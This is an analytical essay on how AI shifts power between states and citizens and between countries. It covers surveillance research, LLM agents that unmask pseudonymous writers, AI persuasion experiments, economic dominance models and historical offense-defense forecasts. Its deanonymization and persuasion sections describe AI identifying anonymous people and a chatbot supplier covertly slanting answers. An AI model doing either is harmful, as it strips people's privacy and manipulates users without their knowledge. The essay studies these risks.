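Collecting surveillance data became cheap first. *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (Schneier and Cohn, 2026) describes how the US government shifted after September 11, 2001 from wiretapping chosen suspects to collecting phone and internet records in bulk. Police now routinely use mass surveillance.

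There were then too few people to go through the results. If a million people each spend ten minutes a day on the phone, listening to every call would take about 21,000 people working eight-hour shifts. If software could transcribe and search an hour of speech for 10 cents, this would cost about $17,000 a day. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that intelligence agencies' AI can probably map people's relationships and predict their movements, though secrecy makes this hard to confirm.

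AI may reduce the work of infiltration. *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) describes a fictional scenario in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that post like ordinary locals for months and then join protest organizers' private chat groups. This would take far fewer people than sending in human agents.

### What happened when Chinese police bought face recognition

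The best evidence that AI helps a government control its citizens comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with records of nearly 3 million government contracts. Local police bought more face-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

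Testing whether the purchases worked was harder. Police buy face recognition where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look like a cause of that unrest. Weather affects whether people protest, and police can't control it, so the researchers compared how much protest-friendly weather increased unrest in places with more and less face recognition.

A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Cameras alone made no clear difference, but AI and cameras together reduced the effect by at least half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also made no clear difference. This makes it less likely that places with more police AI were calmer simply because they had better governments.

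The estimate is a quarter, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Beraja and colleagues also don't claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

The study also provides some direct evidence about labor. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Police spending also improved the technology, and citizens who want to hide have no comparable budget. Companies that won their first police contract after local unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 percent.

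### Which defenses have a fixed threshold

Some of a citizen's defenses have a fixed threshold, and others are a race against the state's AI.

| Defense | Fixed threshold or race | How a state can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Fixed threshold, unless someone breaks the cipher | Search the phone, order the provider to help or infiltrate the group |
| Anonymous writing | Race against better author identification | Order the website to hand over account records |
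| Covering the face | Fixed threshold for a mask that hides everything, race for makeup or printed patterns | Ban masks or track phones |
| Altering photos before posting them | Race against every future recognizer | Use passport photos |
| False data | Race against better filters | Get the true data from banks and phone companies |
| Watching officials | Race, because officials can also hide better | Withhold records or ignore what citizens find |

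Encryption protects users best when the provider also keeps few records. In 2016, an American grand jury demanded data on users of the messaging app Signal. The company could supply only the date an account was created and the date it last connected. Better AI would not have helped investigators learn more from Signal, because the company had nothing else to give them.

But encryption protects a message only on its way between phones. Anyone who unlocks either phone can read it, and so can an informer in the group chat. Encryption also doesn't normally hide a phone's location from the network, which needs that location to deliver calls.

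### Unmasking anonymous writers

Pseudonyms used to protect most people because unmasking one could take a skilled investigator hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do it. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the names and links, and gave an agent a summary of each person's posts. The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 users (67 percent). It named the wrong person 25 times and made no guess for the rest.

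Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so a state could investigate a million accounts for at most $4 million. The test was easier than most real cases because it used people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles and so weren't trying to hide. The agent apparently identified 9 of the 33 scientists it was tested on from interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing.

People who write more are much easier to identify. Lermen and colleagues also split Reddit users' comments about movies into two profiles and tried to match them. When set so that 90 percent of its guesses were right, the software matched 3 percent of users whose two profiles had one movie in common and 48 percent of those with ten or more. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites a 2024 test in which an attacker made eight guesses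 at the author of some Reddit comments. The guesses included the right person 2 percent of the time when the attacker had one comment and 93 percent of the time when it had 16.

AI can identify people who have published a lot from their writing style alone. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 unpublished passages of 150 words, and that it named her every time. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) reports that another journalist, Megan McArdle, found that it needed as few as 124 words of one text but more than 1,100 of others. The model couldn't identify people who had never published under their own names. That gives them less protection from a state, which may have their emails, school essays or letters to the tax office to compare.

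Even conversations with a chatbot can reveal who wrote them. Some services pass a user's questions to an AI company without the user's name or internet address. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the company could still recognize people from their earlier, identified conversations. The company could recognize up to 10 percent of general chatbot users and 50 to 75 percent of programmers using coding agents, though the sample of programmers was only about 30. It would also have wrongly matched up to 10 percent of the people who weren't in its records.

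### The problem of false matches

Mistakes like these matter more when few of the people under investigation are in the state's records. Suppose police check 10,000 anonymous accounts, and only 100 belong to people in their database. The software correctly identifies 50 of the 100 and misidentifies one. It also wrongly names somebody for 1 percent of the other 9,900 accounts, or 99 of them. Two-thirds of the 150 people it names are wrongly identified.

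Police can make fewer mistakes by acting only on the surest matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their software could find about 9 percent of the identifiable users with 90 percent of its guesses correct. Police who must prove a case in court can use such matches as leads and check them by other means. But a government that only wants to frighten its critics can skip the checks, because punishing some innocent people may frighten critics just as well.

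### Can AI disguise a writer?

A citizen can ask a language model to rewrite a post in a different style. Pham and colleagues found that this barely changed how many people the company could recognize. Ma and colleagues got better results by choosing the rewrites of a person's posts together, so that the whole collection resembled other people's writing. This made it harder for an attacker to link the posts, even when the attacker had many of them.

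But their method deliberately keeps the meaning of each post, and Lermen and colleagues' software identifies people mainly by what they say. A writer who mentions a rare job, a small town and a sick dog is easy to find even after the style is changed. To stay hidden, the writer has to leave out such details, which are often what the post is about.

### A published photo can't be updated

Research on protecting photos from face recognition shows why many defenses fail over time. *Fawkes* (2020) introduced a tool that slightly alters photos before their owner posts them. A recognizer trained on the altered photos learns the wrong features, so it should fail to recognize the same person in security camera footage.

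In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. An ordinary recognizer failed to identify protected people 55 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for unprotected people. The protection disappeared once the researchers trained the recognizer on altered photos, which anyone could make because the tools were public.

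The owner of a recognizer could also wait. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and a recognizer released in March 2021 defeated even the updated version of Fawkes without being trained against it. A citizen can't respond by improving the protection on old photos, because the state or a company may already have copied them. One recognizer made mistakes every time when all of a person's photos had the stronger, updated protection, but only 6 percent of the time when half of them had the original protection instead.

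The citizen therefore has to choose a defense that will beat every recognizer anyone builds for as long as the face stays recognizable, because the state needs only one that works. A single unaltered photo can also undo much of the protection, and most adults have given their government one for a passport or driver's license.

Anonymous text has the same problem. *AgentDoxx* (2026) notes that records that seem anonymous when released can become identifiable later, as other information accumulates. A post that no investigator could trace in 2015 may be traceable now, and its author may have forgotten writing it.

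Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think citizens do better if they change their appearance when the camera records them, because they can see which facial recognition systems are in use and adapt. That advantage is weaker if the state keeps the video, because police can run it again later with newer software that the same makeup might not fool. A mask that fully covers the face leaves future software much less to analyze, but governments can ban masks, as Hong Kong's did at protests in October 2019.

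False data tends to fail for another reason, which is that an observer can compare reports over time. Suppose an app reports ten home addresses every night, nine of them random. An observer who sees one night's report has a 10 percent chance of guessing the right address. After 20 nights, the true address has appeared 20 times and each of the others probably only once. To keep the true address hidden, the app would have to invent nine whole lives that fit the person's rent, job and travel.

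### When citizens watch the state

Citizens have sometimes turned surveillance data against officials. In December 2020, the investigative group Bellingcat and its partners identified officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, who had followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. They used phone and travel records that insiders sold illegally, which covered the officers as well as ordinary citizens.

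Exposing the officers did not give Navalny power over them. Russia prosecuted none of them and jailed Navalny when he returned in 2021. He died in prison three years later.

AI can help citizens search far more records than a few volunteers could read. Public records can reveal what police buy, as when Beraja and colleagues traced purchases through a database that China's finance ministry maintains. But a government can stop publishing its contracts more easily than a citizen can stop using a phone.

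Suppose a citizen and the police have the same AI model. The police can use it on passport photos, camera recordings and phone records, and can order companies to supply more data. The citizen can use it on public documents and leaks. The police may also be able to seize the citizen's phone and, in some countries, jail the citizen for refusing to unlock it. AI can help the citizen write more carefully, find spyware and encrypt files properly, but it doesn't provide comparable data or legal powers.

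### When the law matters more than the technology

Two people with the same iPhone can have different protection because they live in different countries. In early 2025, Apple stopped offering British users its strongest encryption for online backups, after reports that the government had secretly ordered the company to provide access. The encryption had not become easier to break. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), people outside Britain could still turn on this encryption in November 2026.

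The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International challenged the secrecy of the UK government's order demanding access to Apple data (The Jerusalem Post, *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*). On November 19, 2026, a tribunal confirmed that the order existed and ruled that the government had not shown that admitting this would damage national security. This was a narrow success for citizens watching the state, since the judges said that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). The tribunal has not yet considered whether the order is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027.

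Law matters most when somebody else holds the data. A caller can't hide the number from the phone company, which needs it to connect the call. The US National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' calls for years, and no app could have prevented it. The end of that bulk collection in 2015 is probably the clearest success against mass surveillance. It took a 2013 leak by Edward Snowden, a contractor, followed by a court case and a vote in Congress.

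American law still leaves large gaps. Ball points out that federal agencies can legally buy bulk data that ties an anonymous social media account to a real name, for example because the account's owner once used it to log in to a delivery service. *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (Bondank, 2026) warns that a network of license-plate cameras can now track dissenters. *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026) calls for states to restrict what companies collect, so that federal agencies have less to obtain. The Massachusetts Senate had passed such a bill by February 2026.

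Technology matters more where courts can't restrain the government. A dissident there gets little protection from a privacy law, but may be safer with an app whose maker is abroad and keeps no records.

Even where courts are strong, limits on collecting and keeping data protect people for longer than limits on searching it. If the law only requires police to get a warrant before searching a database, a later government can repeal that rule and search everything with better AI. That government will find much less to search if the law had prevented the state and companies from collecting the data, or had made them delete it promptly.

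## Could an AI leader dominate without attacking anyone?

An AI leader could dominate without attacking anyone, most plausibly by growing until its economy was far larger than all the others. It could also buy foreign companies, persuade foreign voters or claim resources that nobody owns yet. Air defenses and patched software would not prevent any of this. But the leader would need years of growth far faster than anything AI has produced so far, and other countries would have time to respond.

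Pruet and colleagues observe that general-purpose technologies and long-term shifts in economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Suppose a leader produces a quarter of world output and grows 20 percent a year, while the rest of the world grows 3 percent. The leader's output starts at a third of everyone else's. After *t* years, the ratio is

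(1/3) × (1.2/1.03)^*t*

The leader passes half of world output in the eighth year. After 22 years it produces 9.6 times as much as everyone else combined, or about 91 percent of the total. The result depends heavily on how fast the others grow.

| Leader's growth | Growth elsewhere | Leader's share after 22 years | Years until the leader has 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 91% | 22 |
| 20% | 10% | 69% | 38 |
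| 20% | 15% | 46% | 77 |
| 4% | 3% | 29% | 341 |

Tom Davidson gives a reason why a gap might widen by itself in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A country today can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. If AI and robots did the work, it could, and those workers would produce still more output. In Davidson's simple model, a country's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size:

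*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

*Y*₀ is the country's starting output and *k* sets the speed. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units, the rest of the world has 40, and *k* is 0.001. The leader initially grows at 6 percent a year and the others at 4 percent. After ten years the leader has 150 units and the others have 67. After 15 years the leader has 600 and the others have 100, so the leader's share has risen from 60 to 86 percent. The formula gives the leader infinite output in the 17th year, so it can describe only part of the path.

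Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, so a country with 25 percent of world output would fall behind if the other 75 percent traded with one another. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have that much, but such a bloc might later split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the remaining 25, and partners who foresee this may not join.

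No country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third. A leader producing 60 units would fall to 20 and its rivals would fall from 40 to about 13, so the leader's share would stay at 60%. But if the leader depended more on imports, and its rivals lost only half their output, both sides would produce 20 and the leader would lose its majority.

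Davidson finds imitation the most convincing objection. Followers can buy the leader's products and reverse-engineer them, and the leader's government could prevent this only by stopping its own companies from making profitable sales. Most of the world's workers and factories are also outside any one country. AI companies would compete to sell advice to foreign businesses, so much of the new robot industry might grow up abroad.

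In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter replies that people copy at human speed. If the leader's technology advances 100 times faster than normal, a follower that takes six months to copy a product will end up 50 years of ordinary progress behind. Davidson answers that followers will have AI to help them copy. They disagree mostly about how far behind that AI would be, and whether factories would take months or many years to multiply. If factories take many years, followers can get good AI before most of the growth happens.

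Rockets are a recent case of slow but successful imitation. SpaceX first landed a booster from an orbital launch in 2015. *China's Starlink Response* (Stephens 2026) reports that a Chinese state company recovered one in July 2026 and a private Chinese company landed another in August. If a leader's economy grew 20 percent a year while the rest of the world grew 3 percent, a ten-year delay would be enough for its share of world output to rise from 25 to 61 percent.

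Rivals would see this happening in ordinary trade and growth statistics. They could stop selling the leader minerals and machines, form a bloc of their own, or attack before it was too late. Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention, so the argument covers what might be economically possible without considering whether rivals would tolerate it.

AI's economic effect so far has been far smaller than this argument requires. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that by the third quarter of 2026 building data centers had raised the level of US GDP, not its yearly growth rate, by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent together with the stock market boom. The extra investment came to 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that paid for imported equipment, so much of the money went to suppliers abroad.

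Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. That measure rose by 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Furman told Feng (2026) of the Chinese news outlet Yicai to expect US labor productivity growth of about 2.5 percent a year instead of 1.5, not the 10 percent some people in Silicon Valley hope for. In the last row of the table, a leader with an advantage of one percentage point needs more than three centuries.

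These figures are good evidence that no country is outgrowing the world now. They are weaker evidence about the future, because Furman thinks only about a tenth of companies have learned to get large gains from AI, and Davidson's argument is about AI and robots that can do nearly all work.

### Buying companies, talent and favor

Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A buyer that spent $1 trillion a year would need 200 years to buy half of it, even if prices never rose. Building machines that build more machines could be faster. If $1 trillion of them doubled in value every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months. If they doubled once a year, which was Davidson's original estimate for the period just after AI matches people, reaching that value would take nine years.

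Buying a few bottleneck companies would be much cheaper, but their owners could bargain hard. In the LessWrong discussion, Davidson cites ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. The commenter answers that a company with superintelligence could buy ASML or lure away its employees and suppliers, and that most other industries are less monopolistic. Hiring talented people is easier than buying factories, but those people would be worth less to a leader whose AI did the research.

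Political favor may give an AI leader the best value for money. Candidates, parties and outside groups spent roughly $16 billion on the 2024 US federal elections, less than 2 percent of $1 trillion. Many countries ban foreign donations, but a foreign company can still lobby, hire former officials and promise to build factories in politically important districts. The leader could also openly compensate governments for cooperating. Amadori and colleagues describe a version of the dominance doctrine in which the leading democracies offer their rivals noninterference and a share of AI's benefits if they accept limits on advanced AI.

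Owning a company in another country gives the leader less control than governing that country would. The host government can tax the company, regulate it or seize it. In 1956, Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal Company, whose owners were mostly British and French. Britain, France and Israel invaded, then withdrew under American and Soviet pressure, and Egypt kept the canal. A country that is hard to invade can take back what it has sold with less fear of war, so strong defenses limit the leader's ability to dominate through ownership. But politicians who depend on the leader's money may not want to take anything back.

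### Persuading other countries' voters

AI can change people's minds in one short conversation, but most of the change fades. In experiments described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, a chat of about six minutes moved American voters' support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is unclear.

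Chatbots also did better than campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Talking to a chatbot raised support by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for watching a video advertisement. But the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, so part of the difference may come from the extra time people spent with the chatbot.

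AI can get people to act, too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. That makes AI more useful for mobilizing a leader's supporters abroad than for getting its opponents to act.

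*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against elite debaters, including four world champions, who earned more if they persuaded more people. The AI shifted agreement with a policy by about 13 points and the debaters by about 8. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, which suggests that its advantage came from the amount of information it gave. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

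If a foreign leader got a tenth of a country's voters to have one such conversation, average opinion would shift by 1.3 points at first and by 0.2 points some months later. A well-timed campaign could decide a close referendum, but these experiments give no reason to think it could make a country accept foreign rule. The researchers also paid people to take part, and few voters would spend 14 minutes talking to a stranger's chatbot without being paid.

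The supplier of a popular chatbot already has that attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a campaign use the same AI, its maker gains influence by deciding which positions it will argue for. A supplier could also slant ordinary answers slightly for years, and none of these experiments measured what effect that would have.

A country could respond by testing foreign models for slant and switching to others. It shouldn't count on users to notice the slant, since study participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false. An auditor who asks a model the same question thousands of times has a better chance of detecting it.

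### Claiming what nobody owns

Satellite operators need orbits and radio frequencies, which countries claim by filing plans with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (Forrester, 2026) explains that anyone who files later for the same orbits and frequencies has to coordinate with the first applicant, even if that applicant has launched nothing. The rules limit hoarding by requiring an applicant to launch 10 percent of its satellites within nine years, half within 12 and all of them within 14.

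In November 2026, US regulators allowed SpaceX to put a million data-center satellites into orbit. It must launch 10 percent by November 2035 and half by November 2038 (Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). Meeting both deadlines could mean launching 400,000 satellites in three years. Each year's launches would be about 12 times SpaceX's present fleet of 11,000 (Newsweek, *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*, 2026). SpaceX is therefore far from having the satellites it is allowed to launch, and at least eight other companies have similar plans.

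Countries are also writing rules for space before anyone can take all of it. The day after the SpaceX approval, the ITU adopted a resolution on radio frequencies for lunar exploration, proposed by China, Russia and Brazil. Ten countries have filed plans for lunar networks, and the resolution gives none of them exclusive frequencies, according to the Chinese news site China.com (2026).

A country could collect far more solar energy in space than on Earth, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a country that mines asteroids to build solar collectors, then uses their power to build more. In the essay's model, the area of the collectors grows about 80-fold in four years, so if the first country invested $500 million, a rival that started four years later would have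 to invest $40 billion to catch up. According to the essay, this would be legal today, but Global Security Review notes that the Outer Space Treaty predates space mining, so questions about access and limits on extraction remain open.

A commenter on the essay objects that most of the machinery doesn't exist and that nobody could hide a research program larger than Apollo. Another doubts that rivals with the same technology would wait four years to start. Davidson adds that growth on Earth might settle the contest before anyone builds much in space.

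It is also unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 60 percent of the resources in space. Even a proportional share could make a temporary lead permanent. For example, a country that claimed 90 percent of the sunlight while it had 90 percent of world output would keep most of the energy after others had copied all of its technology.

But a claim lasts only as long as others respect it or its owner can defend it. Collectors and satellites move along predictable paths and cannot be hidden, so rivals that saw the project as a bid for dominance could attack it. Unless the leader could protect thousands of machines, it would have to share enough to keep its rivals from attacking.

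### What it costs to refuse

A country with strong defenses can refuse to trade with the leader, but it gives up the growth that trade would bring. If its economy would grow 8 percent a year with the leader's AI and 3 percent without it, refusing would leave it 38 percent poorer after ten years than trading would. If several countries refused together, traded with one another and used open-weight models, they might grow 6 percent a year and end up only 17 percent poorer. In both cases they would still be richer than when they started, so the loss may be bearable. But each country in the group would be tempted to leave and trade with the leader.

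A country can also limit its economic ties with the leader without ending them. It could buy the leader's medicines and software but keep foreign owners out of its power grid, tax foreign-owned factories, and keep a second AI supplier in case the leader cuts it off. This costs much less than a complete break, but the leader keeps growing.

That growth eventually becomes a military problem. If defense has a 3:1 advantage and everyone spends the same share of output on weapons, the rest of the world can hold out together until the leader's economy is three times as large as all of theirs combined. If the leader grows 20 percent a year and the others grow 3 percent, this takes about 14 years. Cutting the cost of defense to a third would add only about seven years. A defense that depends on a fixed threshold, such as good encryption or a nuclear force that can survive an attack, would last longer,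 though a huge economy could fund extensive research into ways around it.

The claim that cheap defense keeps power spread out is therefore most reliable over a few years, or when growth rates stay close, as they have so far. Strong defenses let a country tax the leader's companies, ban its chatbots and reject its claims with less fear of invasion, but they don't stop the country's voters and businesses from wanting what the leader sells.

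## Can anyone predict which side a new technology will favor?

People can sometimes predict which side a new technology will favor, mostly when it gives both sides more of something they already have. Forecasts about new kinds of weapons have a worse record, with famous mistakes in both directions. Governments that are behind in AI still have to make such forecasts, because many defenses take years to build and they have to choose among them before they know which will work.

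### The cult of the offensive

Before the First World War, machine guns, repeating rifles, barbed wire and railroads made defense much stronger, as the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War showed. Yet between 1892 and 1913, every major European power adopted plans to attack at the start of a war, and many politicians and civilians assumed that attackers had the advantage. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) argues that this belief was a principal cause of the war.

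The French general Ferdinand Foch claimed to prove mathematically that better guns help attackers. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000.

Foch did not account for the protection that trenches give defenders. Suppose one shot in 100 hits an attacker crossing open ground, one in 1,000 hits an entrenched defender, and the crossing takes ten minutes. The attackers then lose about 100 men at the slow rate of fire and more than 900 at the fast one.

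Other officers thought high morale would overcome machine guns and attacking would raise morale. German leaders also hoped that weaker countries would give in to a strong attacker instead of joining forces against it. In August 1914, the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, still thought Belgium might come to terms once it saw how serious its situation was, but Belgium fought, and Britain entered the war.

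Armies had their own reasons to prefer attack. The political scientist Jack Snyder argued in 1984 that offensive plans raised an army's prestige, limited political interference and simplified planning. According to *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (2021), a summary of his article, French officers also wanted to keep long terms of military service. Everyone agreed that short-term conscripts could only defend, so the officers had a motive to insist on attack. German planners rigged war games to support the plan they already had.

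The opening offensives all failed. About 27,000 French soldiers died on August 22, 1914. The Germans had to abandon their advance on Paris after the Battle of the Marne in September, and years of trench warfare followed.

### Did German leaders misjudge the war?

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argues that German leaders understood modern war well. He concludes from newly available evidence that they expected a long and bloody war and provoked it anyway, because they wanted to dominate Europe. Reading notes on his article, *The New History of World War I* (2021), give the example of the Netherlands, which Germany decided not to invade, partly so that a neutral neighbor could keep supplying it with goods from overseas. That precaution would make little sense if German leaders had expected the war to last a few weeks.

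In *Imagined War*, Morgan-Owen (2025) doubts that leaders on any side agreed that the First World War would be short. In the first weeks, for example, Britain ordered warships that could not enter service until mid-1915 at the earliest. In his account, planners favored fast offensives because they hoped to avoid the long war they feared.

The German evidence is more mixed than Lieber's summary suggests. 1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* describes Alfred von Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor, as convinced that Germany could defeat France within a few weeks. Moltke came to expect a long war whatever the plan, but the Prussian War Ministry expected a short one and blocked his attempt to stockpile supplies. All three agreed that Germany needed a powerful offensive. Moltke's staff calculated that by 1917 Russia would be too strong for Germany to win,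 and in December 1912 Moltke said of a future war, "the sooner, the better".

If Moltke knew how strong defense was, 1914 is weaker evidence that experts can't judge the offense-defense balance. A few people judged it very well, including the Warsaw banker Ivan Bloch, who predicted in the 1890s that rifle fire would drive armies into trenches and turn war into a contest of endurance. But Moltke's example also shows that a correct forecast may not restrain a government that thinks its rival is gaining strength. A country falling behind in AI could expect an attack on the leading country to go badly and still prefer it to waiting.

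### Bombers and fortresses

In November 1932, Stanley Baldwin, who had twice been Britain's prime minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". This was a reasonable fear, because bombers were nearly as fast as fighters and defenders had little warning of a raid. By 1937, British planners thought German bombing might kill 600,000 people in two months. German air attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole of the Second World War.

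Baldwin assumed that air defense would stay as it was in 1932. In 1935, British scientists first showed that radio waves could detect an aircraft, and by 1940 Britain had a chain of radar stations and much faster fighters.

He was right that most bombers would get through, but defenders didn't have to stop them all. If an air force loses 5 percent of its bombers in each raid and can't replace them, only 36 percent are left after 20 raids. The forecast also overestimated how much damage each bomber would do and how quickly people would give up under bombing.

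After the trench warfare of 1914 to 1918, many people made the opposite mistake and expected well-prepared defenses to hold. On May 10, 1940, about 80 German soldiers landed in gliders on top of Eben-Emael, a huge Belgian fortress, and disabled most of its guns within hours. Germany defeated France in six weeks, although most of the main forts on the Maginot Line were still holding out when France signed an armistice.

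France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and many of them had thicker armor. But Germany put its tanks in divisions with radios, motorized infantry and air support, while France spread many of its tanks among slower infantry units. So someone who knew the specifications of every weapon in 1939 could still have predicted the wrong winner.

### The cyber Pearl Harbor

In October 2012, US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". He said attackers could derail passenger trains, contaminate water supplies and shut down the power grid across large parts of the country.

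The political scientist Erik Gartzke explained why he thought this unlikely in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013). Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet out of the way while it conquered Southeast Asia. The damage from a cyberattack is usually temporary too, so an attack is most useful to a country whose army is ready to use the time gained. Without such an army, the country would mainly provoke its victim. Hackers also have trouble making threats, because showing how they can break in helps the victim keep them out.

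Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was a good test, since Russia had skilled hackers and an army at the border. About an hour before the invasion, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which the Ukrainian military used. Ukraine began receiving Starlink terminals within days. In April, Ukrainian defenders and foreign companies stopped an attempt to black out part of the country with malware. In December 2023, hackers cut off Kyivstar, a mobile operator with about 24 million customers, but most customers had service again within days. Russia has done far more harm to the power grid with missiles and drones than with malware, because they destroy transformers that can take months to replace.

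This record fits Gartzke's explanation well. But hackers might achieve more elsewhere, because Ukraine had been defending its grid against Russian attacks since 2015 and had a lot of foreign help.

### When a forecast is late instead of wrong

Anyone who agrees with Panetta can say the attack just hasn't happened yet. A warning without a date can't be proven wrong, so it is nearly useless for deciding what to build first.

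Some forecasts do come true late. In 1918 the British officer J. F. C. Fuller planned a campaign in which tanks and aircraft would break through the front and attack the enemy's headquarters. The war ended before anyone could try it, and tanks were still slow and unreliable. Germany did something similar in 1940, after engineers had built faster tanks and put radios in them.

When a predicted event is overdue, a fair way to judge the forecast is to ask what has been preventing the event and what happens once that obstacle is gone. Withers thinks large cyberattacks have been hard to use in war partly because they take so much skilled labor, which AI could replace. The main obstacle Gartzke identifies is that the damage doesn't last, which cheaper labor doesn't change.

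Suppose AI makes large attacks cheap. If an attacker then blacks out a country for weeks, long enough for the attacker's army to advance or the country's government to give in, Panetta's forecast will have come true later than he expected. If such attacks become common but victims keep recovering within days and governments don't change their policies, the forecast will have been wrong for the reason Gartzke gave.

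### Weapons that serve both sides

Some critics think forecasters ask the wrong question, because most technologies can help either side. Railroads helped Prussia invade France in 1870, but in 1914 they helped France move troops to the Marne and stop the Germans.

Lieber's *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000) examines railroads, the artillery and small arms of the late 1800s, tanks and nuclear weapons. Lieber accepts that technology occasionally favors one side, but finds that beliefs about a technological balance have little effect on whether states go to war. His finding is about what causes wars, so technology could still affect who wins them.

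Lieber expanded the argument into a book. *War and the Engineers*, a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, reports that in case after case armies could use greater mobility for defense as well as attack, and could find ways around greater firepower. The reviewer objects that Lieber separates equipment from how armies organize and use it, because he assumes that powerful armies soon learn to make the best use of it. Germany succeeded with tanks in 1940 after years of reorganization and experiments, while France failed to make the same changes.

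In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that the same new technology can have opposite effects depending on how forces are organized and led. His "modern system" is a set of methods for surviving heavy fire. Soldiers spread out, use cover and move in small groups while their own artillery keeps the enemy under cover. In March 1918, Germany used such methods in Operation Michael to break through a front that had hardly moved in three years, mostly with kinds of weapons that both sides already had.

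The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of Biddle's book, explains that armies using the modern system are much less vulnerable to new weapons. But the system is hard to learn, and an autocratic government may not trust its junior officers with the freedom the system requires. The main military gap would then be between armies that have mastered the system and those that haven't.

In a 1996 article, Biddle applied this reasoning to the 1991 Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses as evidence of what a technological lead can do. Biddle attributed the one-sided result to a combination of advanced coalition weapons and Iraqi mistakes. For example, Iraqi crews piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, which made the tanks easier to see but didn't stop American shells. If he is right, a lead of the same size would achieve less against a more skillful army.

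Biddle's argument applies best to conflicts in which defenders can hide, adapt and recover, which include most land battles and, as Slayton found, most cyberattacks. A forecast of those conflicts based only on what an AI model can do will leave out much of what determines the result. The argument does not apply to nuclear missiles, because no arrangement of troops can protect a city from one.

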